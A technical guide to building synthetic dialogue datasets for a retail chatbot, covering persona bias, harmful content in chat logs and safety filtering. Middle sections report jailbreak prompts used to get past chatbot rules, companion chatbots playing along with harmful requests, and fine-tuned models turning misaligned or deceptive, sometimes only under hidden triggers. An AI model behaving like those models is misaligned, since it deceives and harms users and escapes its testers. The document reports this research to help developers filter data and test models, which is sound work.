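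The list of names also has limits. Kim and colleagues point out that focusing on common names may misrepresent marginalised groups. A retailer outside the United States would also need a different list, preferably one based on its own customers.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

A team can also generate several versions of a conversation and keep the best one. In *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models* (2023), Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues used this method at Google to extend the crowdsourced PersonaChat dataset.

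The first step was to create more personas with a 24-billion-parameter model. From groups of similar sentences in PersonaChat's personas, such as statements about people's jobs, the model wrote the question they answer ("What is your job?"). It then wrote further questions and new answers to them. A program combined the answers into five-sentence profiles, rejecting any sentence that contradicted or repeated another, and paired profiles that had several subjects in common.

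For each pair, a prompt called the generator had the model write several candidate conversations. Further prompts to the same model, together called the critic, checked each candidate for toxicity and for contradictions with either speaker's profile. The critic discarded candidates that failed either check and compared the rest two at a time on qualities such as depth, coherence and likeability. The candidate with the most votes became an example for the generator to imitate in the next round. Three rounds produced Synthetic-Persona-Chat, a dataset of 20,000 conversations.

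Jandaghi and colleagues call a conversation D faithful if it doesn't make any statement π in the speakers' profiles less probable:

P(π | D) ≥ P(π)

A speaker whose profile includes being vegetarian can satisfy this rule without ever mentioning food, but would break it by praising a steak. The critic got its verdict by prompting the model with a few examples that people had judged, not by calculating these probabilities. In an evaluation, raters read conversations and marked which of eight statements they could infer about a speaker, four of which came from the real profile. The faithfulness check raised the share of marked statements that were correct from 66.1% to 78.5%.

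There is less evidence for the toxicity check. Perspective, an online toxicity scorer, flagged 53 strongly toxic cases in PersonaChat and one to three in each round of generated conversations. Jandaghi and colleagues attribute the low numbers to their source model's built-in filter, so the critic may have added little. They intended the check to catch bias as well, but its prompt covers only toxicity, so friendly chats in which the engineer is always a man would pass. Yet one of the conversations they removed after generation was a mild complaint about a boss who is "a real jerk", which is milder than complaints that help desks receive every day.

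To test realism, the researchers showed raters a human conversation and a generated one for the same two profiles and asked which came from a machine. Raters identified only the generated one as machine-written in 17.2% of cases after the first round, 18.5% after the second and 8.8% after the third. But after the third round they picked only the human one in 35% of cases, and in the rest they chose both or neither. If the two kinds of conversation were indistinguishable, raters would pick each about equally often. They may have taken fluency as a sign of a human writer, and PersonaChat's paid workers were not very fluent.

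Choosing the best candidate can therefore make a dataset less realistic. Jandaghi and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method, which can't produce realistic low-quality conversations because both speakers are always fluent and nobody interrupts or loses the connection. The generated conversations also covered slightly fewer topics than human ones with similar personas. The critic is the same model as the generator, so it may not detect the generator's mistakes.

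If the retailer always kept the most likeable of five candidates, it would probably keep the one with the calmest customer. It would do better to reject candidates with wrong safety advice and choose at random among the rest.

### The people that source models invent

Developers often use personas to make conversations more varied. But when a source model writes the personas, they reflect its assumptions about who people are, as the occupations in Bian and colleagues' group chats showed.

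Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) examined these assumptions more closely in *The Personality Trap*. They gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality test of 24 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you a worrier?", and asked each model to write a biography of the person who gave each set. The models also had to state the person's age, gender, race, religion, politics, sexual orientation, job and location, none of which was in the answers. The researchers repeated the process ten times with each model.

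| Source model | Women | White | Black | LGBTQ+ | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | under 0.1% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 0% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | 0% | under 0.1% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The invented people had an average age between about 28 and 32. Most lived in large American cities and had jobs in fields such as accounting, technology, design or research. None were Muslim or Jewish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the main exception on race, since 35% of the people it generated were Asian.

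The models differ widely on gender and politics, but they omit many of the same groups. Using several source models would therefore bring the proportion of women closer to half but add hardly any Black customers and no Muslim customers.

Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give every person the highest score for psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The proportion of non-binary people rose from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o, but stayed below 1% with the other three models. The researchers know of no evidence linking psychoticism to non-binary identities in real people, and warn that this association could present these identities as a disorder.

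The questions behind the score partly explain the result. Some ask whether marriage is old-fashioned or whether the person would take dangerous drugs, so the two models may have been reacting to unconventional views rather than to aggression. Either way, a developer who asks for customers who ignore the rules could get a dataset in which almost all of them are non-binary.

These results come from models released in 2024, and GPT-4o simulated the test answers. The models wrote only biographies, so the study doesn't show how much of this would appear in a dialogue, such as a conversation about a dryer, where the customer's race may never come up.

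The obvious remedy is to specify who the customers are, in proportions taken from the retailer's records or public statistics, but this can introduce stereotypes. Amidei and colleagues review earlier research which found that models often portray marginalised groups poorly, and that small changes in a persona prompt can affect how much they stereotype. The retailer could limit the problem by mentioning a characteristic only when it affects what the agent should do, such as when a deaf customer who smells gas may not be able to phone an emergency line.

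### Matching a whole population

Even if every persona is believable, the dataset as a whole can have too many patient customers or too few who give up. *Beyond Individual Personas* (Liu, Khaziev and colleagues, 2026) presents GroupPersona, a method developed at Amazon that copies the mix of behaviour in a set of real conversations.

A language model first labels each real conversation on twelve aspects of the user's behaviour, such as politeness, persistence and what the user does when the system makes a mistake. A program then drops labels that follow from others. For instance, users who give commands to get a task done are nearly always brief, so the brevity label adds nothing for them. Conversations with similar remaining labels form a group, and each dataset in the study had between 73 and 104 groups.

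To generate a conversation, the program picks a group at random, choosing common groups more often. It gives the simulated user a description of that group's behaviour and typical message length, along with the opening of a real conversation. The simulated assistant receives only the conversation.

Liu and colleagues measured the result with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For one aspect of behaviour, let p be the shares of each label in the real conversations and q the shares in the generated ones. With m as the average of p and q, the divergence is

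JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is 0 when the shares are identical. The researchers averaged it over the twelve aspects.

The researchers compared GroupPersona with seven other methods on four datasets, two made from Reddit discussions and two from human dialogues about bookings and general knowledge. GroupPersona's average divergence from real conversations was 0.177, compared with 0.234 for the best of the other methods, Google's. Two samples of real conversations differed by 0.026, so GroupPersona closed only about a quarter of the gap between the Google method and real data. When the researchers sorted the conversations into groups at random, the divergence rose to 0.245, which suggests that GroupPersona's way of grouping them produced the improvement.

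GroupPersona's conversations were also less polished than the Google method's. A language model rated the quality of the real conversations at 6.9 on average, GroupPersona's at 7.5 and the Google method's at 8.1. For training data that should resemble real users, 7.5 is better than 8.1 because it is closer to the real conversations' score.

The comparison somewhat favours GroupPersona, because GroupPersona drew on 1,000 real conversations from each dataset, while the other methods had only the opening of the conversation they were continuing. The measure also treats each aspect of behaviour separately, so a generated dataset could have the right number of rude users and the right number of brief ones, but too few who are both.

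Matching the behaviour of users in the source data doesn't correct for who those users are, and Liu and colleagues warn that their method may preserve biases in that data. They haven't yet tested whether a chatbot trained on the generated conversations works better.

The retailer has enough conversations to use this method, but it shouldn't match all 8,000, because only about one in 200 concerns a dangerous fault and a faithful copy would have just as few. It could instead match the behaviour of customers with dangerous faults, but after setting aside half of those 40 conversations for testing, it has only 20 to learn from. That is too few to estimate proportions, but enough to list behaviours that the generated customers should show, such as answering in two words or refusing to leave the house.

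### Comparing bias in generated and human text

Direct comparisons of bias in generated and human text give more mixed results than these examples might suggest. Generated text is not always more biased, and the result can depend on how researchers count bias.

Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, studied masculine generics in French, which are masculine nouns used for people of any gender. For example, "les étudiants" can mean male students or students in general. Experiments show that readers of such nouns tend to imagine men. The researchers gave six models 10,000 everyday French prompts that contained no masculine generics and counted how often the responses contained them. They compared the responses with answers written by French Wikipedia users and by volunteers for OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project.

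On average, 27.57% of the models' responses contained a masculine generic. This share was significantly higher than in the human-written answers from OpenAssistant, but similar to or lower than in those from Wikipedia.

However, a response that doesn't mention people can't contain a masculine generic. Among responses that did mention people, between about 69% and 76% contained one, with no significant differences between the models and the two human datasets. When individual nouns were counted instead, masculine generics made up between 54% and 59% of the models' nouns for people, compared with 61% in the Wikipedia answers and 65% in the OpenAssistant answers. By this measure, the models were less biased than either group of people. The OpenAssistant figures are the least certain because they come from at most 311 answers.

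The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the choice of model. When the prompt contained a masculine generic, 78.55% of responses did too. These prompts are more likely to be about people, but that doesn't explain the whole increase, because the masculine share of the nouns for people also rose, to between 77% and 80%. A French retailer that asks a source model for conversations with "un client" will probably get mostly masculine forms. Asking for "un client ou une cliente" is an easy change that might reduce this, although the study didn't test it.

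Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, compared people and models doing the same job. For an existing dataset, crowdworkers had read photo captions and written three sentences about each, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The researchers gave nearly identical instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, using a third of the original training captions. They then looked for words that occur unusually often with words for men and women, using pointwise mutual information:

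PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that words a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are their separate probabilities. The score is 0 if the words occur together as often as they would by chance. In the crowdworkers' sentences, words for men were associated with "wrestling" and "poker", and "woman" was associated with "mascara" and "knits". The models' sentences contained similar gender stereotypes. The method produces lists of words rather than a total score, so it can't show which dataset is more biased overall. The people and the models also responded to the same captions, which may have made their stereotypes more alike.

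The clearest difference was that the models repeated stock phrases more than the crowdworkers did, which made their sentences easier to classify. The researchers trained a classifier to guess whether a sentence was the true, possible or false one without seeing the caption. It was right 72% of the time for the crowdworkers' sentences and between 86% and 96% of the time for the models'. GPT-4's false sentences often had people swimming in a pool, a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in the 134,000 training sentences it generated.

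These were single sentences rather than conversations, but the retailer can easily check for the same pattern by listing the most common phrases in its generated dialogues. If a third of the frightened customers are mothers with a baby asleep upstairs, the list will probably show it, even though each conversation seems reasonable by itself.

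## How sexual and other harmful material enters the data

Ordinary prompts to a well-behaved source model rarely produce sexual or violent text. In Alpaca, a dataset from 2023, a model wrote both the requests and the answers. Zhao and colleagues checked it with OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for sexual, hateful, violent and similar content, and it flagged 0.02% of the answers. In WildChat, where real people typed the requests, the service flagged 5.18% of the chatbot's replies. Harmful text usually has identifiable sources, such as a few determined users, a hostile persona or a source model without safety training, so developers can often predict where to look for it.

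### Users who ask and models that play along

Many explicit requests in WildChat are copies of jailbreak prompts, which people share online to get past a chatbot's restrictions. In several of these, the user instructs the model to adopt a sexual persona. One called Narotica appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users, about 18 uses each, and 62% of the replies were flagged by at least one of two detectors. A developer who logs conversations could keep out much of the explicit text by limiting the number of conversations from each user.

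*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reports that when a toxic message has no lead-up in the chat, it is most often the user's first message. Other users turn abusive later. One asks how Spotify stores a file and then insults the chatbot, which is closer to the abuse a help desk receives.

Chatbots often play along when users send harmful messages. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 30,000 screenshots of companion chatbot conversations that people posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, and used GPT-4.1 to classify the replies to strongly harmful messages. The chatbots played along with about 60 to 70% of the sexual and violent messages and 45% of the harassment, and seldom refused. These figures are rough because GPT-4.1's labels matched human labels only 61% of the time and people tend to post their strangest chats.

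Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges. Their counts support this for sexual text, which appeared in the user's first turn in 674 dialogues and in the chatbot's first turn in 383. But a role-play character can be violent from its first line, and the first-turn counts for violence were almost level (662 for users and 623 for chatbots). In the next three turns, chatbots were the more frequent source of violence.

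Mainstream assistants show a milder version of the same pattern. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared publicly. On all five platforms, replies tended to be more toxic in conversations where the user's messages were more toxic, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Some of this correlation may come from replies that only repeat or discuss the user's words.

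In a fully generated conversation, harmful material can come from the developer's prompt instead of a human user. If the appliance retailer asks for a customer who swears at the agent, the source model may write an agent who swears back. Harmful material can also come from seed text, such as a post from the web that the source model is asked to continue. The dataset then contains the post word for word, including any abuse, and the model may continue in the same tone.

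How readily a source model complies with harmful requests depends heavily on its safety training. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations between the public and 25 models, and tested several models on 50 jailbreaking conversations from it. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 74% of replies from Alpaca and 66% from Vicuna, two open models without safety training, compared with 34% from GPT-4 and 16% from the chat version of Llama 2. These models are now old, but a developer whose source model keeps refusing to write an angry customer may still be tempted to switch to one that never refuses.

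### PIPPA: volunteers' role-play logs

Gosling and Dale (2023) call PIPPA partially synthetic because users wrote one side of each conversation and a commercial model wrote the other. The dataset also includes the personas that users invented. PygmalionAI, a community that wanted to train open role-play models, began collecting the logs in December 2022, when good dialogue data was hard to find.

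One member wrote a small program that copied chats and character descriptions from Character.AI, a website where people create characters and talk to them. Volunteers ran the program and sent their logs to a central server, with the option of keeping them out of the public release. That release has 25,940 conversations with 1,254 personas, containing just over a million messages.

Each record contains the conversation, the character's greeting and a description of the character, sometimes with sample dialogue. One character is the narrator of a survival game set in a frozen world. Anime, fantasy and action are the most common categories. The records give the date a volunteer submitted a chat but not the date it took place, so a developer can't tell which version of Character.AI's model wrote the replies.

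Character.AI also lets users discard a reply and request another. If the logs keep only the reply the user settled on, they over-represent the kinds of replies users wanted, including explicit ones if users kept asking for those.

Gosling and Dale scanned the public logs for personal information and removed or altered what they found, but warn that some may remain. They also state that nobody has exhaustively validated the logs, which may contain inappropriate material. Character.AI's rules prohibited sexual content, but the Reddit screenshots show that users of companion chatbots often got around such rules, so the prohibition doesn't guarantee that the dataset is free of it. The paper does not measure how much explicit material the dataset holds, so anyone who wants to train on PIPPA has to measure it first.

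### How long conversations multiply a small problem

The median conversation in PIPPA has 10 turns, but the mean is 40.41 because a few conversations are very long. The longest has 11,491 turns, about 1% of all the messages in the dataset.

A hypothetical set of 100 conversations illustrates the effect of such a gap. If 95 of them have 10 turns each and 5 have 600 each, the mean is 39.5 turns, and the five long conversations hold 3,000 of the 3,950 turns, or 76%. Someone who checks ten conversations at random has a 58% chance of seeing none of the long ones.

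Suppose that one long conversation turns sexual after its first 50 turns and stays that way. It is 1% of the conversations but provides 14% of the turns. If the developer trains on every reply, about 14% of the training replies come from it.

Length also gives harmful text more opportunities to appear. If each turn has the same independent probability p of introducing it, the chance that it appears somewhere in n turns is

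P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each turn independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing harmful material, the chance that a conversation contains any is 1% for 10 turns and 45% for 600. Real turns are not independent, and a model's resistance to harmful requests can weaken as a conversation continues. *UNIWIZ* (Das and Srihari, 2024) gives an example in which COSMO, the model trained on SODA, argues against a user's harmful plan for a few turns and then endorses it. Someone who reads only the opening of a chat can therefore miss harmful material that appears later.

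Some developers split long conversations into pieces, as Zhao and colleagues did with conversations over 2,048 tokens when they trained a model on WildChat. Splitting keeps all the text but separates later replies from the opening that explains them, so a villain's threats in a role-play can look like an assistant's normal way of talking. Capping the number of turns per conversation avoids this and limits any single user's influence. Checkers should also sample individual turns, so that long conversations are checked in proportion to their length.

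### How much harmful text chat logs contain

OpenAI's moderation service is the easiest way to compare datasets, because researchers have run it on most of them. The table gives the share of individual messages it flagged.

| Dataset | Who wrote the requests | User messages flagged | Model replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2023–2024 | Users of a free ChatGPT service | 6.05% | 5.18% |
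| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 2023 (sample of 1,000) | Visitors to a site for trying out models | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat, 2023–2025 | Users who shared their chats publicly | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| Alpaca | A language model | 0.01% | 0.02% |

Most of the flagged text is sexual. In WildChat, 88.51% of the flagged user messages were sexual. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 54,427 of the million conversations (5.4%) contained at least one flagged message. The service marked 33,968 of these conversations as sexual, 21,167 as harassment and 9,499 as violent, with some in more than one category. The 5.4% can't be compared directly with the percentages of messages in the table, because one flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation.

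The true rates are probably higher. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that the service had not flagged. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues also used Detoxify, an open-source classifier, which flagged 8.12% of user messages. At least one of the two detectors flagged 10.46%, but both agreed on only 3.73%. The researchers read messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic. Some flags are mistakes, however. One flagged message in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* is "how can I remove these children?", which is harmless and may well be about code.

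Detectors have particular trouble when the harm lies in the user's aim rather than the wording. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) notes that in ToxicChat, another collection of real conversations with chatbots, harmful aims and dangerous details may be implicit. A low rate of flagged messages is therefore weak evidence that a log of such conversations is safe.

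ShareChat has the most recent conversations and the lowest rates of flagged content of the three large logs. Newer models may be harder to misuse, but people also choose which chats to share and probably leave out the most embarrassing ones. Within ShareChat, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies and 1.8% of those from Perplexity, a search-based assistant that people mostly ask for facts. Across all platforms in ShareChat, Detoxify flagged users' messages more than twice as often as models' replies, while OpenAI's service flagged the replies slightly more often.

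### How a little harmful data can change a model's behaviour

Fine-tuning can spread bad behaviour from the training examples to unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the first well-known case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 answers to programming requests, all with security flaws that the answers didn't mention. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about programming. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that such models can also show rampant sexism. A model could therefore acquire a social bias from data that contains no biased text.

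*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), offers an explanation. A model learns many kinds of character from general text, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones, because they make bad advice more likely, and the model takes on their other habits too. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strongest when the model processes the speech of morally dubious characters. Artificially increasing this activity made the original model malicious, and reducing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

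Estimates of how much bad data it takes to make a model behave maliciously vary widely. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in training sets of 6,000. Malicious behaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with insecure code it didn't appear until 75% of the answers were bad. The internal pattern linked to this behaviour was already stronger at 5%, when the model still passed every behavioural test.

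Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* how such tests can miss the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary chat mixed with insecure code. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But the rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python text, which resembles the training data. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under this prompt was still 22.3%. Some misbehaviour remained when insecure code made up just 5% of the data.

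The trigger can be a topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model's answers to "I feel bored on a road trip" were all harmless, but 8.7% were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. Similarly, if a retailer's chatbot learned rude replies from chats with abusive customers, it might be rude only when a customer swears, and testers who asked only polite questions would not notice.

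Even smaller amounts can have an effect, though less consistently. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added wrong medical advice to an ordinary fine-tuning set. When this advice made up 1% of the data, one small model scored 25% lower on a test of honesty under pressure than before fine-tuning, and another scored 8% lower. On a separate deception test, the second model did better with 5% bad data than with none, so differences of a few points may be noise.

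Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which simulated users talked to an AI therapist and rated its replies. The researchers then fine-tuned the therapist on the highest-rated of these generated conversations. Some users had harmful wishes, such as a recovering alcoholic who wants to start drinking again. The trained model was deceptive in 27.9% of test cases when no users had such wishes, 30.5% when a tenth did, 28.8% when a fifth did and 36.5% when all did. The effect of a small minority is therefore uncertain, but choosing conversations by user satisfaction becomes risky when many users have harmful wishes.

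Most of this research uses bad advice or bad code, so it is unclear how far the results apply to sexual text. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) found that models trained to comply with harmful requests comply with more of them but don't develop the same broad misalignment. Explicit chat logs consist largely of such compliance, so training on them may mainly make a chatbot write explicit text too readily.

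Vulgar language alone seems to do limited harm. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a forum post, describes training a small Llama model on about 2,000 accurate answers full of swear words, after first considering sexually explicit text. The model became crude and sometimes selfish, but only a minority of even its worst-rated answers were malicious. The model that graded the answers also marked down harmless ones for swearing, so an automatic score would have exaggerated the damage. Another post, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, reports misalignment after training on harmless but vulgar text. These experiments are small and informal, and a direct test with sexual text would be more useful to chatbot developers.

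More recent work suggests that no single percentage of bad data is safe in every case. Reported rates depend on the dataset, the model and the training method, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same kind. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traces misalignment to individual training examples and concludes that sorting them into good and bad is too simple. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model whose original training text had been filtered still became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, just as the others did.

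### Whether to remove harmful text or keep it

The evidence favours removing harmful replies, because those are what the trained model learns to write. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on correct advice instead of bad advice caused no broad misalignment. The evidence is less clear on whether developers can repair a model afterwards. The same researchers trained a misaligned model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which removed nearly all the misbehaviour their test could detect. But Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 examples of good chat and could still bring out the misbehaviour with prompts that resembled the insecure code. Removing harmful replies also can't catch traits that leave no visible sign in the text.

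Deleting whole conversations also removes examples of abusive users, so the trained model may respond badly to them, and the developer has fewer examples for training a detector. Zheng and colleagues therefore left the unsafe conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and attached the moderation service's output to each message. They used flagged messages to fine-tune a small model, Vicuna-7B, as a moderator. On 110 difficult messages, its F1 score rose from 0.35 to 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71. Llama 2's small chat model scored 0 because it refused to label nearly all of them. The test was small, but it shows that labelled harmful text can be useful outside the chatbot's own training set.

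Keeping harmful replies in the training set with a label is riskier than removing them. One version of this, inoculation prompting, pairs each bad example with an instruction that makes the behaviour acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn it as its normal conduct. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevents misbehaviour on ordinary questions but turns the instruction into a trigger for it. Similar instructions also triggered the misbehaviour, even ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the trained model had written the examples, but it didn't disappear. A label such as "offensive conversation" could create the same problem.

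A better option is to keep the harmful message and give it a good reply. ProsocialDialog, the smaller dataset that Kim and colleagues used to train COSMO, has 58,000 such conversations. But they average only 5.7 turns, and COSMO gave in to a persistent user, so short exchanges may not teach a model to maintain its position.

UNIWIZ tries to fix this with longer arguments. Das and Srihari took about 6,500 questionable remarks from ProsocialDialog and about 10,000 negative intentions from Atomic10x, the collection of statements used to build SODA. They asked Claude 2.1 to write conversations in which a user keeps defending one of these remarks or intentions and the assistant keeps answering with reasons. They then had it continue each conversation using facts about related subjects. After quality checks, 17,638 conversations remained, with an average of 17.3 turns.

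The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B, an open model, on UNIWIZ and another on ProsocialDialog plus a dataset of factual conversations. On 300 unsafe prompts, Claude 2.1 picked the UNIWIZ model's reply as better 57% of the time. Claude 2.1 had also written the UNIWIZ data, so it may have been biased toward replies that sounded like its own. The two models also learned from different factual conversations, so the longer arguments may not explain the difference. Both datasets pair harmful remarks with good replies, so the comparison can't show whether pairing works better than removing the remarks.

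The retailer's choice should depend on who wrote the harmful text. It should keep an angry customer's message, because someone reporting a smell of gas may well swear. If the agent was rude in return, the team should have a person write a new reply or check one written by a model. It should then train the chatbot only on the agent's side of the conversation. To see whether this helps, the team can send the same abusive messages to chatbots trained with and without these conversations and compare their replies.

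### Lawful adult content and unlawful material

A filter that removed every sexual scene between adults would remove material that an adult fiction app needs. The developer should still check that the contributors agreed to this use. The developer should also keep the data out of products for a general audience, where it would be unsuitable but not unlawful.

Sexual material about children also appears in real logs, and it has to be handled differently from other harmful material. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* includes a user's request for a long sexual story about a 13-year-old girl. Chu and colleagues found a Reddit post in which a chatbot had written a sexual fantasy involving a minor, and the most popular comments praised the app. Developers must remove unlawful material from every dataset, including detector training sets, whatever its training value. They can't keep it by adding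 a warning label or a good reply. The law on written material and the duty to report it differ between countries, so a team should get legal advice before anyone copies or forwards what it finds.

Checking messages one at a time can miss unlawful sexual material, because a character's age may appear only in the persona description or hundreds of turns before the sexual text, and a user can continue a story by typing "more". The developer has to check the whole record and, if it contains unlawful material, should remove the entire conversation and any persona that prompted it.

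## Filtering harmful content

A safety filter is any tool that removes harmful conversations from a dataset, such as a list of forbidden words or a large language model. Developers usually run the fastest filters first, so that slower models and human reviewers have fewer conversations to check.

### Writing down what counts as harmful

Published definitions of harm differ, so a team has to define it for its own product. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 372 studies and sorted harmful text into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias. Such text can be explicit, such as a slur, or implicit, such as sarcasm that hurts only people who know the background. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) treats any sexual description of a person as sexual content. That rule would suit an appliance retailer but would remove most of an adult fiction app's data.

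When filtering conversations, the team also has to decide whose messages can make a conversation harmful. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) classifies a conversation with a companion chatbot as unsafe if the chatbot introduces a harmful subject or goes along with one the user introduces. By that definition, a conversation in which a customer swears is safe as long as the agent stays civil, which suits a retailer that trains its chatbot only on the agent's messages.

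The retailer might forbid sexual text, threats, insults from the agent, and safety advice that contradicts the answers its staff approved. Standard lists of harms don't cover a retailer's own safety advice, so a ready-made filter is unlikely to catch those contradictions. Before running any filter, two people should label the same 50 conversations using the retailer's list. If they often disagree, the list is worded too vaguely for a filter as well.

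### Broken text, duplicates and word lists

Simple structural checks come next, because using a model to score a conversation with missing speakers wastes compute. In SODA, these checks removed far more conversations than the safety tools did.

Finding exact duplicates only takes a program that ignores capitals and spacing. For near duplicates, it can list every run of five words in each conversation and compare the lists A and B:

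J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of runs the two conversations share, divided by the number of distinct runs across both. The team might delete one of the pair when J is above 0.8. Duplicates matter for safety because a harmful conversation that appears fifty times has about fifty times the influence on training. They also distort estimates of how common harmful text is. In WildChat, for example, thousands of copies of one jailbreak prompt have this effect.

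A word rule flags a conversation if it contains a listed word. It is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged something. But it can't distinguish "this cooker nearly killed us" from a threat, and it misses an agent who humiliates a customer in polite language. Word rules are therefore better for choosing which conversations to examine than for deciding which to delete, except when a listed word has no possible use in the product.

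### How classifiers and guard models decide

A classifier learns from examples that people or other programs have labelled. It gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the team removes everything above a threshold.

A guard model is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe according to a written list of harms. Qwen3Guard, Qwen's guard model, takes instructions, a list of harm categories and the conversation as input, then outputs a label and a category for the latest message. It also has a third label, "controversial", for text that some products would allow. To create training examples for this label, Qwen trained a strict and a permissive version of the model and used the texts on which they disagreed.

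Other guard models take the definition of harm as a question. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents one from the French AI company Mistral. The developer writes a yes-or-no question, and the program turns the model's raw scores for the two answers, a for "yes" and b for "no", into a number between 0 and 1:

s = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If a is 2 and b is 0, s is 0.88. The retailer could ask, "Does the agent tell the customer to use a switch or a flame near a suspected gas leak?" It would still need to test whether the model answers that question reliably.

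### Checking each reply and the whole conversation

A filter that checks messages one at a time can't detect replies that are harmful only because of the message they answer. For example, "Yes, go ahead" is a good reply to a customer who asks whether to book an engineer, but a deadly one to a customer who smells gas and asks whether to light the hob.

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) found that 5% of Wikipedia comments in one experiment got the opposite toxicity label when labellers couldn't see the discussion's title and the previous comment. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reports that context mostly changes labels from non-toxic to toxic, so a filter that doesn't see the context will mainly err by keeping harmful text. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that context made classifiers more accurate, but they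 tested the classifiers of 2020, which had few examples labelled in context to learn from.

Harm also tends to appear later in a conversation. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who tried to draw companion chatbots into specific kinds of harm. Across ten chatbots, 9.80% of dialogues with one reply were unsafe, compared with 28.14% of those with seven. Among the unsafe seven-reply dialogues, the first reply was safe in 83.58%, and the first five were all safe in 15.92%. Ordinary users are less persistent, so most datasets would have lower rates of harm.

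To catch harm wherever it starts, a team can run the filter on the conversation up to the first reply, then up to the second, and so on. Liao and colleagues trained their guard model, CompanionGuard, on dialogues cut in this way. They ended each unsafe dialogue at its first unsafe reply, and made a safe example by ending the same dialogue one reply earlier, so the model had to learn which reply made the dialogue unsafe.

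Extra turns give harmful text more chances to appear, and checking each one also gives a filter more chances to flag harmless text by mistake. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, each independently, it will flag at least one reply in 9.6% of harmless conversations with ten replies. A team that checks every reply therefore needs a higher threshold for flagging each one than it would use to check the whole conversation once.

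A final check of the complete conversation can find patterns that aren't visible in any single reply, such as an agent politely asking for the same proof of purchase four times. But it can't replace checking each reply separately, because one bad reply is easy to miss among hundreds of good ones. Separate checks also let the team rewrite only the bad reply and keep the rest.

### What a filter does to 100,000 conversations

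Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 conversations (2%) are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It removes 1,800 harmful conversations and 4,900 harmless ones. Although the filter classifies at least 90% of each group correctly, only 27% of the conversations it removes are harmful. It leaves 93,300 conversations, of which 200 are harmful.

If h is the share of conversations that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, the proportion of removals that are right, also called precision, is

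hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, so it catches more harmful conversations and wrongly flags more harmless ones. The rates below for the looser and stricter settings are also invented.

| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Removed | Removals that are right | Kept | Harmful among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 70% | 1% | 2,380 | 59% | 97,620 | 600 |
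| Original | 90% | 5% | 6,700 | 27% | 93,300 | 200 |
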